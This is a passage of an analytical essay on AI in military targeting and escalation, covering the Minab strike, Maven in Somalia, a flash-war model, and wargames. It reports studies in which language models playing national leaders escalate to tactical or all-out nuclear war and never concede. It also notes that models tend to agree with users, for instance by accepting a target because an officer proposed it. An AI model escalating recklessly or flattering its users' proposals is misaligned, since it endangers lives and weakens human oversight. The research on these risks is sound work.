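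If the officials are right, this was a kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not measure. The cadets erred by following wrong advice, whereas at Minab, staff apparently took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound.

AI's role in choosing the school is still unknown. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. Either a model picked the building out of new imagery, or the software ranked an entry that people had put into a database years earlier. The second seems more likely, because the old entry already had the wrong label. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Nobody has said publicly how long that person looked at the file or whether it contained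 a recent picture.

Some people suspected Anthropic's Claude, partly because the company had quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon days before the strike. An article in Lawfare rejects the focus on AI and blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets. That explanation fits the reported facts best, since a wrong label in a database could have led to the same attack without AI. But software may have made the error harder to catch. If it turns old entries into a ranked list within seconds, fewer people handle each entry and can notice signs of a mistake, such as a playground.

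Minab was not machine-paced combat in the strict sense, because the building could not move. Washington created the deadline by deciding to attack so many targets at once. This is compatible with General Caine's account of months of planning, since staff can spend months on a target list and still have little time for a last look at it. Looking at a recent picture of each of 1,000 targets for five minutes would take 5,000 minutes, or one 12-hour shift for seven people. This would have been far less than a full check and would have required recent pictures of every site, but it would have had a good chance of saving the school.

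### Somalia before and after Maven

A single disaster can't show whether AI makes such errors more common. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept, looked for a pattern in American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Most of the figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

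| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes to somewhat over 30 of the 153 later ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

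The rules for strikes changed in the same year. Oladipo (2026) reports in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that the Pentagon lowered the threshold for drone strikes, let less senior commanders approve them, and required less certainty about civilian casualties. Previously, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. These changes alone could explain why there were more strikes and more deaths per strike.

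It is also unclear how much Maven affected the strikes. Kraus writes that the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it, though its detections were wrong more than half the time. The number of strikes it assisted is still secret, so Shabibi could compare two periods but not strikes with and without AI. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, stresses that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who claim it did, but a modest improvement would be very hard to detect in these data.

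Shabibi's most detailed case comes from Syria. In October 2019, while American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm.

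This commander may really have been short of time, with soldiers 300 metres away and a vehicle moving. Maven had made the vehicle visible sooner but could not show who was inside. Without the software, the three men might have driven past unseen, but a car full of armed reinforcements might have too.

### How AI could improve the checks

People made similar mistakes long before Maven. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes the American bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed 42 staff and patients, and a drone strike in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in the Kabul strike. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten would have lived if AI had reached military drones sooner. Nobody can test that claim now, but it is plausible that software would have detected something the crew missed.

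*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on thousands of incidents to identify the kinds of error that software might prevent. In one incident, a pilot matched a threat report to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces. A program that compares the reported position with the aim point could catch this error even if the pilot was tired.

After Minab, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence on a target for anything that should disqualify it, according to a source cited by Hindustan Times. This is the most promising use of AI for checking, because a program can reread thousands of files overnight. To flag the Minab target, it would have needed access to the system that held the analyst's 2019 observations, or to a recent picture.

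A second check helps most if it does not repeat the mistakes of the first. Suppose a reviewer misses 20 percent of the bad targets and a program misses 30 percent. If their errors are unrelated, 6 percent of the bad targets get past both. If both rely on the same old database entry, they will miss the same targets and the program will add little. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so a model might accept a target because an officer proposed it. One precaution would be to have the model describe the site before it receives the proposal.

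Software can also free time for people to check, but commanders decide how to use that time. Suppose an analyst spends 50 minutes collecting information on each target and 10 minutes checking it, and so completes eight targets in an eight-hour shift. If software cuts the collecting to 5 minutes, the analyst can either check eight targets for 55 minutes each or 32 targets for 10 minutes each. The army's ambition of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests that it would prefer more targets. Summers argues that governments should instead decide now which judgements must stay with people, and use the same technology to improve oversight.

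An experiment could test whether AI makes up for having less time to check each target. The organisers would plant errors in a list of otherwise valid targets, such as a school that is still labelled as a military site. Teams would get 20 seconds, 2 minutes or 10 minutes for each target, with or without AI software. If teams with the software caught as many planted errors in 2 minutes as teams without it caught in 10, and didn't reject more valid targets, the case for AI would be strong. If teams with the software still missed most of the errors at 20 seconds, commanders would know that a 20-second approval is a weak safeguard.

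Armed forces could learn the same from a war only if they recorded which strikes used AI and how long each check took, then compared civilian casualties in similar strikes under the same rules. The United States apparently keeps no usable record of this. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. But when Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated the case, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI.

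## What happens when both sides act at machine speed

If two automated forces respond to each other within seconds, each time a little more strongly, a small clash could become a large one before anyone steps in. No known war has escalated this way, so the evidence comes from a stock market crash, wargames, and simulations in which language models play governments.

### How many exchanges fit before people step in

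Suppose Red attacks, Blue answers with b times the force of Red's attack, and Red then answers with a times the force of Blue's. One full exchange multiplies Red's force by a × b. If people need a time T to step in and each exchange takes a time r, Red's force grows from x₀ to

x = x₀ (ab)^(T/r)

The fighting grows if ab, the product of the two sides' response ratios, is greater than one and dies down if it is less. Restraint by one side can be enough to stop the growth. If Red answers each attack with 1.375 times the force it received and Blue answers with 0.8 times, the product is 1.1 and the fighting grows. If Blue cuts its ratio to 0.7, the product falls to about 0.96 and the fighting dies down, even though Red is as aggressive as before.

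The results below assume that people need ten minutes to step in.

| Time per exchange | Exchanges in ten minutes | Final force if ab = 1.1 | Final force if ab = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | about 300 times the start | 0.2% of the start |
| 1 minute | 10 | 2.6 times the start | 35% of the start |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 1.21 times the start | 81% of the start |

If the product is 1.1 and people step in after ten minutes, a clash with five-minute exchanges will have grown by 21 percent. With ten-second exchanges, it will be 300 times its original size, even though neither side is any more aggressive. Stepping in after five minutes would reduce that to 17 times. Two forces that tend to hold back would also calm down sooner with ten-second exchanges than with five-minute ones.

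The model leaves out limits on drone supply and the time weapons take to reach their targets. If Red's first attack used 10 drones, sixty exchanges would require about 3,000, and most units would run out long before that. If an attack drone needs three minutes to reach its target and each side waits until it has been hit, an exchange takes at least six minutes. Ten-second exchanges are realistic mainly for jamming and cyberattacks, or where software responds to a launch as soon as it detects one.

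Real factors aren't constant either. A heavy attack may persuade the other side to stop, or it may cross a line and trigger a much larger response. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical example of the second case. Governments program "red lines" into their drone fleets to look tough, each violation sets off an excessive counterattack that crosses another line, and leaders who try to reverse this look weak at home. The scenario shows how such escalation could happen, but it isn't evidence of how likely it is.

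The fighting may continue even if people step in. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warns that handing operations to machines could make wars harder to control and harder to end. Jamming can also block an order to stop.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

People who worry about such a "flash war", a term used in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, often compare it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Trading programs were reacting to one another faster than people could follow.

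To protect against falling prices, an investor set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. But high volume doesn't always mean that many people want to buy. Fast-trading programs were passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

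The escalation model applies here almost directly. If each contract the algorithm sold led to k contracts of trading in the next minute, the algorithm would then sell another 0.09 × k contracts. Its sales would grow from minute to minute if k were greater than about 11.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, according to the regulators' report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). That was less than half of the 80,000 or more contracts that long-term sellers sold. Long-term buyers bought about 50,000. The regulators found no manipulation, though American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash.

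At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Prices steadied when trading resumed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that the algorithm kept selling into a rising market until 2:51. The pause therefore worked by giving buyers time to return, even though the original trigger was still active.

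The Chicago exchange could stop all trading in the contract at once because it handled every trade, but no equivalent body can pause both sides in a war. A military force that pauses alone may give its enemy five seconds to act unopposed. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, whereas heavy losses may make an enemy fight harder. Exchanges later cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices, but a missile strike cannot be reversed.

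The crash is good evidence that programs that each follow a simple rule can produce a result none of their owners wanted. Armed forces are arguably less able to prevent this than traders, since they can't test their software against the enemy's beforehand. People also need to notice what is happening before they can use the time they have. The crash took 13 minutes to reach the pause, longer than the ten minutes in the example above, and the algorithm was still running six minutes later.

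### RAND's game with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia full of autonomous weapons. People played the governments, with China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other. China left many battlefield decisions to AI but put crews on many of its ships. The American side kept people in charge but sent mostly uncrewed machines.

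The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the moves. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.

China next began submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down the uncrewed ones. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

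RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The moves in the foundation's account are better evidence for two other causes. First, the Americans did not understand what a machine had ordered. Second, China seems to have treated the destruction of uncrewed vehicles as a minor step, while the allies considered it serious enough to justify killing a submarine crew. People made the decision to kill the crew, and nothing in the account suggests they had only seconds to make it.

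The players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to signal resolve. That is risky if the enemy misses the signal, or if the software acts on its new setting before anyone has replied. RAND judged that keeping people in charge of mostly uncrewed forces was the least escalatory arrangement. In the game, however, that arrangement left China to decide when to escalate. One game with one set of players can reveal such a problem, but not how common it would be.

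### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can play the same crisis many times, which is rarely practical with people. In the best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one model played all eight countries in each simulation. On each of 14 simulated days, it chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed sudden escalation that was hard to predict. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, according to the team's policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and a single model without this training is weak evidence of how much the training helps.

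In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment to see whether users could reduce the escalation themselves. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. The game scored actions from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
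|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness in the model's answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| An instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, of which there had been about six across the ten unmodified runs. A model told to consider de-escalation should be expected to escalate less, but the size of the effect is useful to know because the instructions were fewer than 50 words long. Even so, the average score climbed to 6.5 by the last day. The game didn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, so we can't tell what they gave up through restraint.

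More capable models have done worse in a harder game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had chosen the action knew this was an accident.

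| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Gemini chose it directly once. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a minimal gesture to surrender, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

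Journalists and experts often say that 95 percent of the games involved tactical nuclear use. In Payne's paper, 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, which is very different from a nuclear attack. The table's rates imply tactical use in at least 16 of the 21 games, so the 95 percent figure may also be true of tactical use.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, and its share of wins rose from zero to 75 percent. The deadline was a turn after which the loser could not recover. It did not shorten the time the model had to think, so the result concerns desperation more than haste. Deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

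The design of a war game may produce some of the escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers. In two of them, the models set their own aims and found a way out of the crisis. In the third, League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson don't claim to have found the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

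*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points instead to the texts that models are trained on. Writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom appear in the training texts. Both explanations could be right, since a model trained mostly on writing about coercion may still need a goal before it coerces anyone.

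*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, with about 380,000 answers from eight models. In single questions about crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, 1.9 percent of the time, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation. These rates are much lower than Payne's, probably in part because a single question has no opponent to beat and no losing position to escape.

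The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, reordering the options each time, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the country they were advising was North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same history of an invented conflict in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary.

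Such simulations can show how a particular model responds to a given set of instructions, and an armed force would be wise to run them before using a model for advice. They can't show how likely a war is, because a model has nothing at stake when it loses a simulated city. They also don't show what people would do. As Jensen and colleagues note, an earlier US–China game found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but there has been no nuclear war to compare either with. The simulations also reveal little about pace, since they count turns rather than seconds.

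### Why striking first could pay

A government may also start a war because it fears that its enemy's machines will strike first. Suppose a war would cost it 80 units of damage if it struck first and 100 if the enemy did. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the chance p that the enemy attacks. On this crude reckoning, striking first looks better only if p is above 80 percent. More generally, with F as the cost of a war after striking first and S as the cost after being struck, the condition is

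p > F/S

If autonomous weapons could destroy most of the enemy's forces before they could respond, F might fall to 30, and a 30 percent fear of attack would be enough. The enemy can do the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to fear the other. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Speed is dangerous here only if it widens the gap between the results of striking first and striking second. Dispersed or well-hidden forces narrow that gap.

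*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) surveys 52 articles that Chinese official media published between 2017 and 2020. One Chinese military writer called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war and expected AI to strengthen it. Another described autonomous weapons that would wait in ambush over a wide area until the right moment for a surprise attack. Some also expected cheap robots to make war more likely by lowering its cost.

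Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that none of these articles discussed how a first strike might escalate. The omission is worrying, but most of the articles were newspaper pieces, not plans, and other Chinese military writing stresses stability. A few of the writers disagreed with the rest and argued that AI-driven war would be so destructive that governments would act to limit it.

Burgess Laird, who contributed to the RAND study, describes further dangers in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020). If one side slows its attacks to signal that it wants to talk, the other side's software, if written to exploit every opening, might attack harder. A swarm sent to destroy Russian air defences in Kaliningrad could also hit radars and command posts that Russia needs for its nuclear forces, and Russia might conclude that the attack was really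 meant to disarm it.

Laird's last danger was partly tested in June 2025, when Ukraine's truck-launched drones struck Russian long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Ukraine is much weaker than Russia, so we can infer little from this one case about a war with the United States, but it shows that such an attack doesn't automatically lead to nuclear use when people have time to consider their reply.

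### Whether faster analysis could calm a crisis

Software that interprets events faster could also prevent escalation. In a study of conflict in space, Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020) at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, argue that AI could strengthen deterrence by helping leaders assess threats sooner and more accurately. If a satellite stops working, for example, a government that can quickly establish that debris caused the failure has no reason to retaliate, so its factor in the model falls to zero for that event.

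Suppose a government has ten minutes to respond and its analysts need six to work out what happened. Software that does the analysis in one minute gives leaders nine minutes to decide instead of four. But they could instead attack five minutes sooner, and if both sides do that, neither gains any time to think.

Johnson takes the opposite view, that AI tools will be fundamentally destabilising in strategic decisions because they replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. That seems too sweeping, since some tasks, such as establishing whether a satellite hit debris, require little empathy. The objection is stronger when AI is used to judge an enemy's intentions, and Payne's games offer some support for it. The models often described the danger signs in an opponent's behaviour correctly, then predicted restraint just before that opponent escalated.

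### Nuclear warning and launch

The stakes are highest when a government must decide whether a warning of nuclear attack is real. A long-range missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose, for illustration, that confirming the launch takes 5 minutes, and sending orders and launching in return takes 10. The leader then has 15 minutes to decide. If the missile comes from a submarine near the coast and needs only 12 minutes, the other steps take longer than the flight, leaving no time to decide.

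That deadline applies only if the government wants to launch before the incoming missiles land. A country whose submarines would survive the attack can wait until it knows what happened. How long a government has to decide whether to launch therefore depends largely on where it keeps its weapons, and AI that analysed warnings instantly would add only a few minutes.

The case for automatic missile defence also doesn't apply to a nuclear launch. The certainty needed to fire at a ballistic missile, C/(C + L), was low because a missile that got through could kill far more people (L) than a mistaken shot (C). Launching nuclear missiles does not stop those already in flight, so it may save few lives (L), while a mistaken launch could kill many millions (C). If C is 100 million and L is 1 million, the warning needs to be about 99 percent certain. Governments still threaten to retaliate because the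 threat may prevent an attack.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system apparently mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches and reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. Software could apply the same test, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

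The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed its leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats it as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggests that weaker states losing ground might want something similar. Leaders who know that retaliation is assured have less need to act on a doubtful warning, but a fault in the system could start the war it was meant to deter.

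Nuclear weapons can be autonomous for reasons other than speed. A RAND paper on AI and nuclear deterrence describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, taking about two days to travel 5,000 kilometres. The drone needs autonomy because radio works poorly under water. The paper also notes that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on whether to escalate. This is the more immediate concern, because the promises that seven of the nine nuclear powers have made to keep people in control of nuclear use do not cover what those people read before they decide.

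AI might also threaten the submarines that allow a government to wait before responding to an attack. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers well enough to make a disarming first strike possible. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such a search, even one run by an AI far more intelligent than people. Even if he is right, a government that believed its submarines were exposed would have a reason to launch on warning, which would leave it minutes to decide instead of hours.

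## How far the trend is planned and how far it arises from battlefield pressure

Governments have planned for decades to strike sooner, but few official documents propose removing people from the decision. Target lock and much of the command software used in Ukraine arose from battlefield pressure, while most of what the United States and China are building now was planned. When the American documents of 2026 call for speed, they mostly mean buying and fielding equipment faster rather than choosing targets faster.

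### What each explanation predicts

If the trend is planned, officials should have named speed as a goal before the systems existed. If it grew out of many uncoordinated local decisions, autonomy should appear first where jamming cuts radio links, operators are scarce or data pile up, and sometimes before any policy allows it.

A strategy signed in 2026 can't have caused Project Maven, which began in 2017, and may only put an official label on what units already do. The Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex and American network-centric warfare, however, are evidence of planning, because both aimed at faster strikes well before today's AI existed. A shorter kill chain was therefore a planned goal, but neither concept settled which decisions machines would make.

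Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Untying the Ooda Loop* makes the most direct case that the trend arises from battlefield pressure. It argues that "tactical necessity" is changing Boyd's loop, often without anyone noticing. In its account, software first merges observing and orienting into a single step of recognition, and in the end a machine predicts and acts, guided by the algorithm's confidence score. But the article also describes strategists who have argued for years that the army must know and act faster than its enemies, so officers who automate a step under pressure may be doing what their leaders have long asked for.

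### The American documents

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in its "Speed Wins" section that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He didn't define alignment, which could mean that AI behaves as its makers intended or that offices agree with one another.

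Most of the strategy concerns how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI. Officials who refuse a request for data from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. A monthly board can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a funding review. In DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026), Hegseth calls slow testing, contracting and security approval "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences."

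The strategy also covers speed in combat. Hegseth told the AI office to measure "operational cycle-time" in seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He wanted a first demonstration of each project within six months, and the Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the deadline. The written goal came before the system, which fits the explanation that the trend is planned.

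The strategy's public text contains no instruction to remove people from decisions, but its measures of success could encourage this. The AI office is to track each project's deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on missions. None of these measures counts the mistakes that human reviewers catch. A project manager who cut a two-minute check would immediately improve the cycle time, but the harm might become apparent only after a strike went wrong.

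Some Pentagon projects have also departed from the department's own guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Of the officials responsible for ten AI projects, four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

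Battlefield pressure is an unlikely cause of the gap between policy and practice in this case, although such a gap is one sign of an unplanned trend. The leadership's priorities are enough to explain the gap. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles were never binding. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others.

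The US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish, is the closest thing to a plan for removing people from decisions. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It also says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

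The doctrine's phrase "may require" describes a possibility, and other passages warn against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true in 2026 even if the doctrine is right about later years. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision took several years and drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future conditions. The chapter therefore looks like planning for an expected shortage of time, and there is no sign that it was prompted by American officers running out of time in battle.

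### Delay as a risk, and Project Agincourt

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 is about permission to field equipment. ExecutiveGov reports that commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. The delays it addresses are waits for legal and safety reviews, radio frequencies and permission to connect to networks. Lawyers should normally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. If an office hasn't answered a request after 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office.

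None of this shortens the time for deciding whether to fire at a particular drone. According to the Pentagon's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* appears to reprint, existing rules on operational use still apply. But the memo makes refusing a request harder than granting it, because anyone who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version dated 5 November has officials record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

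The memo sets out a plan made in response to real pressure, since unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases. It could put a flawed weapon into service sooner, but it does not change how long the weapon's operator has to decide.

Hegseth's plan for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, announced two days after he signed the memo, is also mainly about acquisition. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He set up Project Agincourt to prepare the command over the following year by having soldiers, engineers and companies work together on robots and by moving money closer to front-line units. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the lesson he drew from Ukraine was the need for a system that adapts quickly.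 A force could update its drones every week without shortening the time an officer spends on each target.

The command does not exist yet. According to National Law Review, the president could create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command in its defence bill. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which the Pentagon promises to send the president a nominee by 7 January and aims for the command to start work by 1 October 2027.

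That memo also gives the command's approved mission, which is to build affordable unmanned forces at scale, keep adapting them and win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy loses more money than the robots cost. The mission does not mention how fast targets are chosen or whether a person chooses them. The army's follow-up orders call for autonomous "fires", meaning artillery and missiles, by fiscal year 2028. An autonomous launcher might only drive and reload itself, while a person still chooses its targets.

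Planned spending on autonomous warfare could lead armies to delegate decisions to machines even if nobody intends it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group began with $225 million and that the budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion, or 240 times as much. It also finds that one small attack drone in Ukraine typically needs three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who approves the attack. At that rate, 1,000 drones in use at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. An army that buys the drones but lacks the people to operate them will have to automate some of their jobs, possibly including the approval of targets.

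| American document | What officials want to speed up | Position on human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, January 2026 | Adoption of AI, and also the operational cycle | No stated goal of removing people |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | The time from sensor to weapon | Full autonomy may become necessary |
| Counter-drone memo, September 2026 | Approval to field equipment | Rules on use unchanged |
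| Autonomous Warfare Command's mission, November 2026 | Building and adapting robots | Not mentioned |

### China's plan for intelligentised warfare

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so jamming at the front or losses of drone operators cannot explain its interest in military AI.

"Intelligentised warfare" is the Chinese army's term for war in which AI is built into weapons, command and supply. In Chinese doctrine it follows mechanised warfare, fought with tanks and aircraft, and "informationised" warfare, in which networks connect them. Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentisation of the military at the Communist Party's 2017 congress. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and at the 2022 congress Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent forces.

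As far as outsiders can tell, the systems came after the plan. The army was still experimenting in 2017 and published its requests for AI command tools only in 2023 and 2024. This sequence fits planning very well, but the plan's content came largely from watching others. The army's theorists learned more from AlphaGo's victory at Go than from any battle. A government that plans because it expects its rival to plan is also under pressure, even in peacetime.

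Chinese doctrine treats faster decisions as an advantage, but removing people is not an official goal. The writers who expected a battlefield singularity still gave commanders ultimate authority. The army newspaper's growing insistence on human command might reflect a firm commitment, or editors might think officers need reminding. The Communist Party has its own reason to keep humans in command, since software that starts attacks by itself would weaken the party's control of the army.

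### Ukraine and Russia

Ukrainian and Russian command software supports the view that the trend arises from battlefield pressure. Volunteers started Ukraine's Delta in 2016, and its makers added functions such as live video and drone flight coordination as the war made them necessary. According to CSIS, Russia's Glaz/Groza software also grew out of front-line demand. It displaced a centrally designed command network that Russia had worked on for twenty years and has effectively shelved.

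The United States has usually worked from the top down. The Pentagon starts with a grand concept for connecting everything, then spends years pushing it towards users while each service builds its own version. Moscow is now building Svod, an official, centrally planned equivalent of Delta, which arose from battlefield pressure.

Target lock also came from the front, where crews needed a way past jamming. The shortage of operators is a separate and stronger pressure towards delegation. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, reports that one Ukrainian brigade said it lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in one week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. That week was surely exceptional, but the shortage of soldiers is chronic. Ukrainian front-line units operate at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, which makes every trained operator hard to replace.

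Mykhailo Fedorov, as defence minister, responded that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield." The near-term aim is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, and the ultimate objective is full autonomy. Moving a pilot to Lviv protects the pilot and leaves decisions in the pilot's hands, but it makes the drone depend more heavily on a radio or internet link. Full autonomy would take those decisions away from the pilot too, a goal few governments have openly adopted. Ukraine adopted it because it was short of people, and faster decisions would be a by-product.

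Ukraine's tests of autonomous weapons in occupied Crimea also show practice running ahead of policy.

### Delegation as a game

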